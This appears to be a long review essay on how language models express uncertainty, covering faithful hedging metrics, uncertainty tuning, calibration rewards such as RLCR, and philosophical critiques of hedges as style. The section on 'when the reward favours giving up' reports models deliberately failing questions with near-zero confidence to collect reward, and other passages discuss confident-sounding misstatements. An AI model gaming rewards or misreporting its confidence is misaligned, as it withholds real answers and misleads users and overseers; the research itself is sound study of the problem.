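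To report the model's own uncertainty, a hedge has to vary with the model's confidence in each answer. Under the proposal, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. The proposal covers factual questions with clear answers, but not fiction or contested topics. Yona and colleagues also want models that can search the web to use the same signal, so that they look things up only when they are unsure.

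### A target inside the model

Matching a model's words to its intrinsic confidence looks easier than eliminating false statements, because the words and the confidence are both properties of the model. Eliminating false statements would require matching its output to the world, and no finite model can store every fact. A model whose confidence in an answer is 0.6 needs only to detect that level and choose a suitable phrase, whether or not answers at that level tend to be true. Yona and colleagues conclude that better training could in principle completely solve the problem of matching words to confidence. Developers could also train and test for this match without an answer key, which the remedies based on grading all require.

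Outside software can measure a model's intrinsic confidence by collecting twenty more answers, but that doesn't mean the model can use the same information halfway through a sentence.

The argument for usefulness, unlike the argument for feasibility, also assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the example of the 100 answers, hedging helps because answers given with 60% confidence are in fact right 60% of the time. If the model were right only 20 times, its hedges would match its confidence just as well, but they would badly mislead a reader who took them as the odds of being right.

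The reasons for matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty, rather than to its accuracy, go back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). The practical reason is that a model that cannot tell its true answers from its false ones would have to hedge everything equally if its hedges had to match its accuracy. The other reason is honesty. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy forums and is now very sure of it. If the model hedged according to the claim's real chance of being true ("I think so, but I'm really not sure"), it would misreport its own confidence.

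### Scoring the invented novel

The 2024 paper also supplied the definition that later work uses. It splits a response *R* into assertions *A*₁ to *Aₙ* and gives each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by how the response words it. Intrinsic confidence again comes from repeated answers, here by counting how many of *k* new ones contradict the assertion:

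$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting answers}}{k}$$

The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers:

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose the chatbot describes Ortvik's real novel without hedging and adds that she "may also have written" a second, *The Tidewater Ledger*. The researchers then draw ten more replies. All ten agree about the first novel. On the second, one reply repeats the title, seven contradict it (five give a different title and two say she has published only one book), and two don't mention a second book. The scores below again take "may" to mean 30%.

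| Assertion | Wording | Decisiveness | Contradicting replies | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortvik wrote her first novel | plain | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Her second novel is *The Tidewater Ledger* | may | 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.3 | 0 |

The response is perfectly faithful, with a score of 1, although the second novel doesn't exist. If the chatbot had stated the second title plainly, the gap on that assertion would be 0.7 and the score 0.65. The score would also be 0.65 if the chatbot had kept "may" for the second novel and needlessly used it for the first, so the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little.

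The two replies that don't mention a second novel count in favour of the claim here because they don't contradict it. Yona and colleagues test for contradiction because models often add detail, and a test that required answers to mean the same thing would treat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as disagreement about where Barack Obama was born. The rule works well for short questions with one answer each, but in longer replies it counts leaving out a claim as support for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply that neither supports nor contradicts the claim as half a contradiction, which lowers the confidence in *The Tidewater Ledger* to 0.2. Counting only replies that give the title lowers it to 0.1, and "may" then expresses too much confidence.

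The score for a fabrication also depends on how the judge divides the sentence into assertions. The response states without a hedge that a novel called *The Tidewater Ledger* exists, and the samples support this no better than before. If the judge counts it as a third assertion, the gap on that assertion is 0.7 and the score for the whole response drops to 0.77. A judge that extracts only the claim about authorship will miss this gap.

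### Averaging over levels of confidence

A plain average of these scores over many questions favours models that are usually sure. If a model never hedges, its gap on each answer is 1 minus its confidence, so its average score equals its average confidence. Such a model would score 0.9 if its samples agreed 90% of the time.

Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). It sorts responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness scores within each bin, and averages the ten bin averages with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.95 in the top bin and 0.05 in the bottom one, for a cMFG of 0.5.

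They used it to test three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works, many of them obscure, and on Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. Another language model rated how confident each answer sounded and checked whether twenty further answers to the same question contradicted it. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best results to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but the wording was still only weakly related to the models' confidence. The models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated some doubtful ones plainly.

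Wording unrelated to confidence can score as high as 0.75 when the answers cover the full range of confidence, although the usual baseline is 0.5. A model that is always decisive would score 0.5, but one that hedged every answer at 50% would score 0.75, because it would be 0.25 away from its confidence on average. No model in the 2024 tests scored that high. A cMFG below 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of faithful hedging unless the wording also rises and falls with confidence.

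Liu and colleagues fix a different flaw. If a model's confidence never falls below 0.6, six of the ten bins are empty, and filling them with 0.5 gives even a perfectly faithful model a score of only 0.7. Their revised version, cMFG*, puts equal numbers of responses in each bin, weights each bin by the range of confidence it covers, and ignores levels the model never reaches. But this raises the score for a constant hedge. A model with confidence spread between 0.6 and 1.0 could score 0.9 by hedging everything at 80%.

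### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Since prompting achieved so little, Bryan Eikema, Evgenia Ilia and colleagues tried training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which makes training examples out of a model's own answers in five steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Split it into assertions.
3. Estimate the confidence in each assertion from how many of the model's other answers contradict it.
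4. Attach the hedge that matches this confidence, from "certain" above 0.9, through "possible" between 0.4 and 0.55, to "impossible" at 0.1 or below.
5. Join the hedged assertions into a new answer.

They did this ten times for each of 5,654 PopQA questions, skipping the second step because nearly all the answers contained a single assertion. They then trained the model to reproduce the hedged answers. No step uses the correct answer. The training is meant to change how the model words its answers without changing the mix of answers it gives. In one version, a second language model worked the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, a template added a phrase such as "It is possible" at the end. On a single graphics processor, making both sets of examples took 15 hours and training each model took about two and a half hours.

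The cMFG scores on 932 separate PopQA questions were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Tuned, hedge woven in | Tuned, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, where the 13B model with woven-in hedges scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on PopQA, 3.3 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA. Using a different list of hedges made almost no difference.

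A score of 0.78 is only slightly above what a constant 50% hedge would earn, but this model used a wide mix of hedges. The same mix assigned at random across levels of confidence would have scored roughly 0.63, so the model's hedges follow its confidence to some extent. The evidence is weaker for Tülu, whose score of 0.71 is below the 0.75 ceiling.

The mix of hedges is itself strange, since the tuned 13B model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the questions. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied in one sample that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. For *The Tidewater Ledger*, a confidence of 0.3 would produce "unlikely", and 0.1 would produce "impossible". "Impossible" happens to suit this book, which doesn't exist. But low agreement shows that the model has no settled answer, and "impossible" is a firm denial. If one sample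 in ten contained the right title of a real book, the method would teach the model to deny the right title.

Liu and colleagues retested the method on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science, with less encouraging results. The method raised the average cMFG* of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.66 and that of Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.67, but Qwen3's accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%. Much larger commercial models scored in a similar range when given a prompt designed to bring out their uncertainty, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70.

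### Decisive answers and the competition for effort

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues respond that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that in a long answer the model can hedge a single date or line of code unobtrusively. This is a fair response for long answers, but when someone asks for one fact, the hedge covers the whole answer. The response also doesn't address how models are trained. If human raters choose the plain version over the hedged one, training on their preferences will remove even small hedges.

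Yona and colleagues regard work on hedging and work on making models more knowledgeable as complementary. To those who may worry that the first draws attention away from the second, they point out that developers already have strong commercial reasons to add knowledge. Their proposal also depends on developers continuing to do so, because a model that faithfully reports its own uncertainty will not hedge when it is confident and wrong. Only better knowledge can correct these errors, which they call "honest mistakes".

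### Falsehoods that the model repeats

If all ten replies had named *The Tidewater Ledger*, the model's intrinsic confidence in the title would be 1.0. Stating the title without a hedge would be perfectly faithful, and adding "may" would lower the faithfulness score. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* acknowledges that tuned models can still be "confidently wrong".

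Errors of this kind can be common. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) put financial questions to three open models, asked each question eight more times, and counted the wrong answers that the model repeated every time. These made up 5% of all answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 14% for Gemma 2 9B and 19% for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 was wrong about 30% of the time, so faithful hedging would have left nearly two-thirds of its errors without a warning. On a second set of financial questions, repeated wrong answers made up 4–7% of each model's answers.

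*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers the models gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen 8B. This is a hard test because near-certain answers leave little variation for any measure of agreement to use. Still, a measure based on the probabilities in the model's final layer reached 0.69 and 0.73 on the same answers, so the models held some information about their errors that resampling did not reveal. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly find that methods for detecting hallucinations pick up consistency instead of correctness.

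Yona and colleagues reply with the example of the conspiracy forums, in which a model that is confident in a falsehood reports its state truthfully by sounding confident. This defends the model's honesty, but the reader wants to know whether the book exists, and how the model would answer next time is useful only as evidence of that. The range from 5% to 19% suggests that the quality of this evidence varies a great deal. Invented titles may be a favourable case, since a model with no record of a second novel has many plausible titles to choose from and its samples are likely to differ.

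### Which uncertainty to report

The view that a hedge should report the model's own uncertainty also assumes that the model has a single uncertainty to report. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured intrinsic confidence in three ways on the same passages of step-by-step reasoning: from token probabilities, from the model's internal activations, and from agreement when the model rewrote each step ten times. The results differed by measure. Across whole passages, the rank correlation between confidence and decisive wording was 0.63 when confidence was measured by token probabilities and 0.10 when it was measured by agreement between samples. The paper suggests that models may have no single signal of uncertainty for words to express.

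Reasoning passages are harder to score than short answers, but even for a short answer, measured confidence depends on choices made outside the model. Without randomness in sampling, every reply would give the same second novel, and measured confidence would be 100%. Post-training has a similar effect. Yona and colleagues note that it tends to concentrate a model's output on its most likely answers, which makes samples agree more often without adding any knowledge. They suspect that the base model's uncertainty is often a better guide to the model's knowledge, and they list preserving it through post-training as an unsolved problem.

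### Stale examples and copied style

Training on fixed examples creates another difficulty, which Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. Base models rarely express doubt about themselves, so developers have to teach them to do so with examples, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. If an example pairs a fact with "unlikely" and the model later learns that fact, the example becomes wrong and trains the model to express doubt it doesn't have. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reduces the problem by taking the hedges from the same model just before training, but any later training can outdate the hedges.

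Reinforcement learning can update the target confidence as the model changes. Liu and colleagues had the model answer each training question 32 times and attach a confidence figure to every sentence. They estimated the current model's intrinsic confidence from these samples and rewarded figures close to that estimate. They also rewarded accuracy, and a separate language model later turned the figures into hedges. This raised the average cMFG* of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.77, but that of Qwen3 8B fell from 0.54 to 0.51, so up-to-date targets alone were not enough. Both models reached at least 0.83 once the training gave extra weight to faithful answers for which the model had also correctly predicted its own faithfulness. Liu and colleagues trained the models only on PopQA, and accuracy did not fall.

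Even a high score could come from imitation. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a rule such as "hedge whenever the question mentions someone obscure" without drawing on its own confidence. Such a rule could score well on PopQA, because models tend to be less sure about obscure people. But it would produce "may" for Ortvik's first novel, which the model knows, as well as for her second. To rule out imitation, researchers would have to alter the model's internal state and see whether the hedges change, or check whether a model predicts its own confidence better than another model can from the question alone.

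Gani and colleagues found a clear case of hesitant style without matching doubt. They compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning passages written by DeepSeek-R1, which are full of hesitation and self-correction. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence rose slightly by both internal measures, from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. The decisiveness of a Qwen model's wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of its confidence barely changed and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

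## The view that stated confidence should match the chance of being right

Faithful hedging, the standard that Yona and colleagues propose, does not warn readers when a model is confident in a false answer. A stricter standard requires expressed confidence to match how often the model is right. A model that named *The Tidewater Ledger* in every reply would still have to hedge if the titles it repeats that consistently often do not exist.

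The argument for judging stated confidence by outcomes is that people use answers to make decisions. A librarian might have to decide whether to spend an hour tracing Ortvik's second novel, when finding it would save five hours of other work. The search is worth the time if the book has more than a 20% chance of existing. If the model's stated confidence is 10%, and claims given that confidence are true about a tenth of the time, she can skip the search. If 10% means only that one reply in ten would repeat the title, she also has to know how often such titles are real, which varies between models and subjects.

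### What developers ask for in writing

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. The same item says Claude should not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which is closer to faithful hedging. A model can meet both demands only if its confidence is well founded. Hedging every claim would not meet them, and the document treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

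OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 edition. Guidelines are instructions that context alone can override. The October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists "expressing uncertainty" as one way to reduce the impact of errors such as a wrong medication dose, so it also addresses what happens when a claim is false. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. A question that assumes Ortvik wrote a second novel would contain such a premise.

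Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of the aims in these documents. Training a model towards the outcome standard also requires a reward that is highest when the stated probability matches the chance of being right.

### A reward for the right probability

The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues want in benchmarks affect whether a model answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead reward what the model says about its answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of how sure it should be, and ends with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

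$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
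| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 on every row, so training on it would not push the model's stated confidence toward any particular figure. A model that said "100%" every time would not be penalized for it.

Under RLCR, an answer with chance *p* of being right, given with confidence *q*, receives an average reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Stating the true chance gives *p*², and any misstatement lowers the reward by the square of the gap. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error gives a perfect score to wrong answers stated with 0% confidence. RLCR avoids this problem because a deliberately wrong answer receives at most 0, which is never more than *p*².

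Other proper scoring rules can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score adds ln *q* to the reward after a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) after a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence, and its penalty has no limit. If a right answer also earns one point, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence averages about −0.07. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule avoids the problem if correctness carries enough weight.

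RLCR does not teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. If titles like *The Tidewater Ledger* are right one time in ten, giving one with 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average. A model that maximized this reward would therefore keep giving doubtful titles and state low confidence in them.

### How RLCR performed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked facts it needed to answer. They tested it on held-out questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained only to predict whether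 the first model's answers are right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
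| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). RLCR made it informative while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. The HotpotQA result probably makes RLCR look better than it is, because a missing paragraph is a visible sign that an answer may be wrong, and a model can learn to look for it. RLCR still did best on the other datasets, which have no such sign, but its ECE of 0.21 there means that stated confidence was typically about 20 percentage points away from accuracy.

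Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.26 with the ordinary reward to 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy stayed about the same at 73%. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.25. A variant first trained on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated still, with an ECE of 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

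Training with the reward improved calibration more than instructing the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and used less than half as many tokens.

They also checked whether the confidence figures were consistent with each other. If a question has one right answer, the confidence a model gives to different answers across repeated attempts should add up to no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on unfamiliar datasets. For example, the model might give 60% to one title for Ortvik's second novel and 60% to another when asked again.

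### Averaging over every threshold

A different starting point leads to the same reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by training a model under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a threshold *t* stated in the prompt and drawn at random for each training question. The model learned to refuse more, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Moon's experiments with stated thresholds had much the same result.

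Wu and colleagues then took the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence *q*, and outside software shows the answer only if *q* is at least *t*. For each threshold, a right answer on display earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and withholding earns 2*t* − 1, which keeps the break-even point at *t*. The training reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$R(q) = \int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qc - q^2$$

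This is the RLCR reward written differently. At *q* = 0.6 it gives 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, as in the table above. The derivation shows that a model that earns a high reward is useful to readers with every tolerance for error, from those who want any guess to those who want only near-certainties. A developer who cares more about some readers can give their thresholds more weight and get a proper scoring rule other than the squared error.

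Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, their model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.71 for GPT-5, which they only prompted for a confidence figure. Its accuracy was 40%, compared with 36% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 68% for GPT-5. A small model can therefore be much better than a large one at recognising when it is wrong, even if it is wrong more often.

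Wu and colleagues tested the same model, without further training, on SimpleQA, whose short questions about obscure facts are much closer to the Ortvik case. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 after it. They conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The improved ranking of answers partly supports this, but the confidence figures were still poor. The model answered 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error, on a smoothed version of ECE, fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, but still too high for the librarian to plan her day using the model's stated confidence.

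The method can also flag single claims. The model splits its solution into steps and gives a confidence for each, and the interface highlights any step below the reader's threshold instead of deleting it. In the Ortvik reply, it would highlight the sentence about the second novel but not the description of the first. Marking every step for training would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues used only the final answer and combined the step confidences into one figure. Multiplying them can leave individual steps overconfident. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, a reasonable figure for a wrong solution, although each step looks fairly safe. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give its weakest step about 11% to produce the same overall figure. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the lowest-figure version reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62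 before training.

### A score at the end or a flag on the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence score given after the answer with a marker the model can write while reasoning. The paper uses the RLCR reward to train the model to give the score. After training, accuracy was still about 35%, but ECE had fallen from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers given a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

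The marker is a hedge that is either present or absent. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right, *p*, is below about 57%, because 3.5*p* is then greater than 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Training on outcomes could therefore teach a model when to use a word such as "may" without having it state a number, although the developer has to fix the cut-off in advance.

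A marker in the middle of the reasoning also comes early enough for software to act on it. If the model wrote one just before naming Ortvik's second novel, the software could search a library catalogue before the reader saw any title. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still had none. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of replies that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, so part of the accuracy gain probably came from better formatting.

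### Turning scores into hedges

Most people read a model's sentences, so a calibrated score helps them only if the wording reflects it. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) trained models on answers whose hedges matched how often similar predictions were right. The resulting hedges were well calibrated. The aim was to attach uncertainty to every answer instead of withholding some.

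Yeh and colleagues edit a model's answers without changing the model itself. Their software draws 20 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes one from the largest group. In the version that worked best, the share of answers in that group serves as the raw confidence, which is then corrected using a curve fitted on questions with known answers. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 60% of the time, the curve lowers 90% to about 60%. The software then looks up hedging phrases that readers take to mean roughly the corrected level of confidence, and a second language model rewrites the answer to include them.

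This method differs from faithful hedging in its correction, which uses whether past answers were true to change what the model says about new ones. Across five open models and three benchmarks, it cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% when the curve came from the same benchmark and by 30–62% when it came from a different one. Giving the rewriting model the corrected figure without the list of hedges worked less well.

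Using one curve for all answers can correct the general level of confidence without improving discrimination, because the curve moves every answer with 90% agreement to the same new figure, whether the answer is true or false. The test also used three small language models in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings of hedged sentences, but the benefit to people is still an estimate.

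### When the reward favours giving up

Critics of confidence rewards worry that models will learn to collect them without becoming more honest. Under some of these rewards, a model can get more reward by deliberately failing some questions and stating a confidence near 0 than by trying to answer them. Damani and colleagues tried some rewards with this loophole and found no concrete sign of models using it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find models using it, and they call the behavior confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

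They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on their own version of the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
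| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on the squared error lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, even though the penalty was still bounded. This difference suggests that the model was failing selectively. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It did no visible harm on an easier mathematics set, so a developer who tested only on that set would have missed the problem.

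In some of the deliberate failures, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which looks like the honest abstention Kalai and colleagues want. With the doubled penalty, an honest answer earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is over 50%, the same break-even point as a confidence target of 0.5. Whether replying "Unknown" counts as gaming depends partly on whether the developer wanted the model to abstain. The DeepMath result is harder to excuse, because a model trained for correctness alone got 53% of the easy problems right. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should decline or speculate with a confidence near 0.

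The approach can still work despite this objection, because Tan and colleagues also establish which rewards give no incentive to fail on purpose. A reward is safe in this sense if and only if it is a weighted average of threshold penalties of the kind Wu and colleagues use, plus an optional bonus for being right. RLCR meets this condition. The logarithmic score can also meet it, if it is given a smaller weight and the stated confidence is kept from getting too close to 0 or 1. With these changes, it did not reduce accuracy in their experiments.

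Safe rewards can still differ in which direction they push a model that has not learned its exact chance of being right. Squared error penalises 20 points too much confidence as heavily as 20 points too little. Other safe rewards penalise overconfidence more, and models trained with them generally stated lower confidence relative to their accuracy. However, the most cautious of these rewards considerably reduced accuracy on DeepMath, with 33% of easy problems right instead of 53%.

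### Claims without an answer key

Every method so far needs a person or program to mark answers right or wrong. Tan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, noting that they assume one answer per question, with no partial credit, and that grading mistakes can distort what the model learns. For example, a grader with an incomplete bibliography would mark a real but obscure novel as invented. The model would then learn the chance that the grader will mark its answer right, which is not quite the same as the chance that the answer is right.

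Many questions people ask have no answer key. If a model says that a contract clause is probably enforceable, or that a friend's silence may mean embarrassment, nobody will record the outcome and score the answer. Anthropic's wording, which refers to evidence and sound reasoning, also covers these claims, but a reward based on outcomes cannot be applied to them directly. Faithful hedging has an advantage here because it needs no answer key.

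Wu and colleagues' method for single claims gets more out of a small number of answer keys by using a grade on the final answer in place of a grade on every step. This suits mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the result wrong. But the claims in a reply about a novelist are mostly independent. The invented second novel doesn't make the description of the first one wrong, so grading the main answer would teach the model little about the sentence on the second novel.

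### From a confidence figure to ordinary prose

It is still unclear whether a habit learned on quizzes affects how a model writes. The evidence on transfer is mixed even for numerical confidence. RLCR had an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and Wu and colleagues' model had an error of 0.46 on SimpleQA. Those tests also kept the quiz format, with one question, one answer and a request for a number.

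The RLCR reward scores the stated confidence figure but does not score the wording of the sentence beside it. A model could state a confidence of 0.1 at the end of a reply and still write, without hedging, that Ortvik's second novel was *The Tidewater Ledger*. If the product hides the figure, or the user never asks for one, the reader sees only the unhedged sentence.

A model that puts its probability estimate into words might use the wrong ones. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports the mean probability that goes with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. The means were 1.00 for "pretty sure", 0.71 for "I think", 0.68 for "almost certain" and 0.65 for "I'm confident". People would put "almost certain" well above "I think", so these phrases could mislead readers who took them in their usual sense, even if the model's estimates were exactly right.

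## The view that hedges are learned style, not reports

Sceptics think phrases like "almost certain" and "I think" don't report a model's confidence, so they would expect mix-ups like GPT-4o's use of the two. On their view, the model writes that Ortvik "may also have written" a second novel because "may" suits sentences of that kind, and it would use the same word even if all its other replies named the same title.

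On this view, models first pick up hedges from pretraining text. Biographical notes on obscure writers, for example, often contain phrases such as "may also have written", which a human editor chose after looking for evidence and finding little. The model learns where such phrases usually appear without doing any of the editor's checking. Post-training need not tie the hedges to the model's own confidence. Raters comparing two replies see only the text, not how the model would answer if asked again, so a "may" that matches the model's confidence earns the same score as one that doesn't. Hedges then become more or less common depending on whether raters like modesty.

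### From Frankfurt to the polite liar

The philosophical form of the argument comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from a bullshitter, such as a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the passage in which Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter always misrepresents "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to, but need not deceive anyone about the facts.

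The post introduces a 2024 paper of the same title by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that reads like a normal human reply, so its output is produced without regard for truth, even when it happens to be true. They call this soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, and they are less sure that a language model can have that intention.

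The argument also applies to hedges. "I believe" presents a sentence as the result of weighing evidence. If the model weighed no evidence, the phrase misdescribes how the model produced the sentence, even if the claim is doubtful.

But a process that is indifferent to truth can still produce informative output, as a thermometer does. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that engineers design thermometers to track temperature, whereas developers design language models to produce plausible text. That is a fair distinction, but whether a model's output tracks anything is an empirical question that its design alone can't answer.

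*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) bases the argument on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that rewards replies people prefer, rather than on next-token prediction. By DeVilling's criterion, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes on the audience rather than on the evidence for it. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the trained model sounds sure whether or not it has grounds to be.

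One of DeVilling's examples shows that a perfectly calibrated model can still have this problem. The model gives 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so readers never learn that there is a 30% chance that each answer is wrong. DeVilling proposes judging wording by the ratio of how confident it sounds to how much evidence supports the claim. The ratio should ideally be about 1, though DeVilling concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

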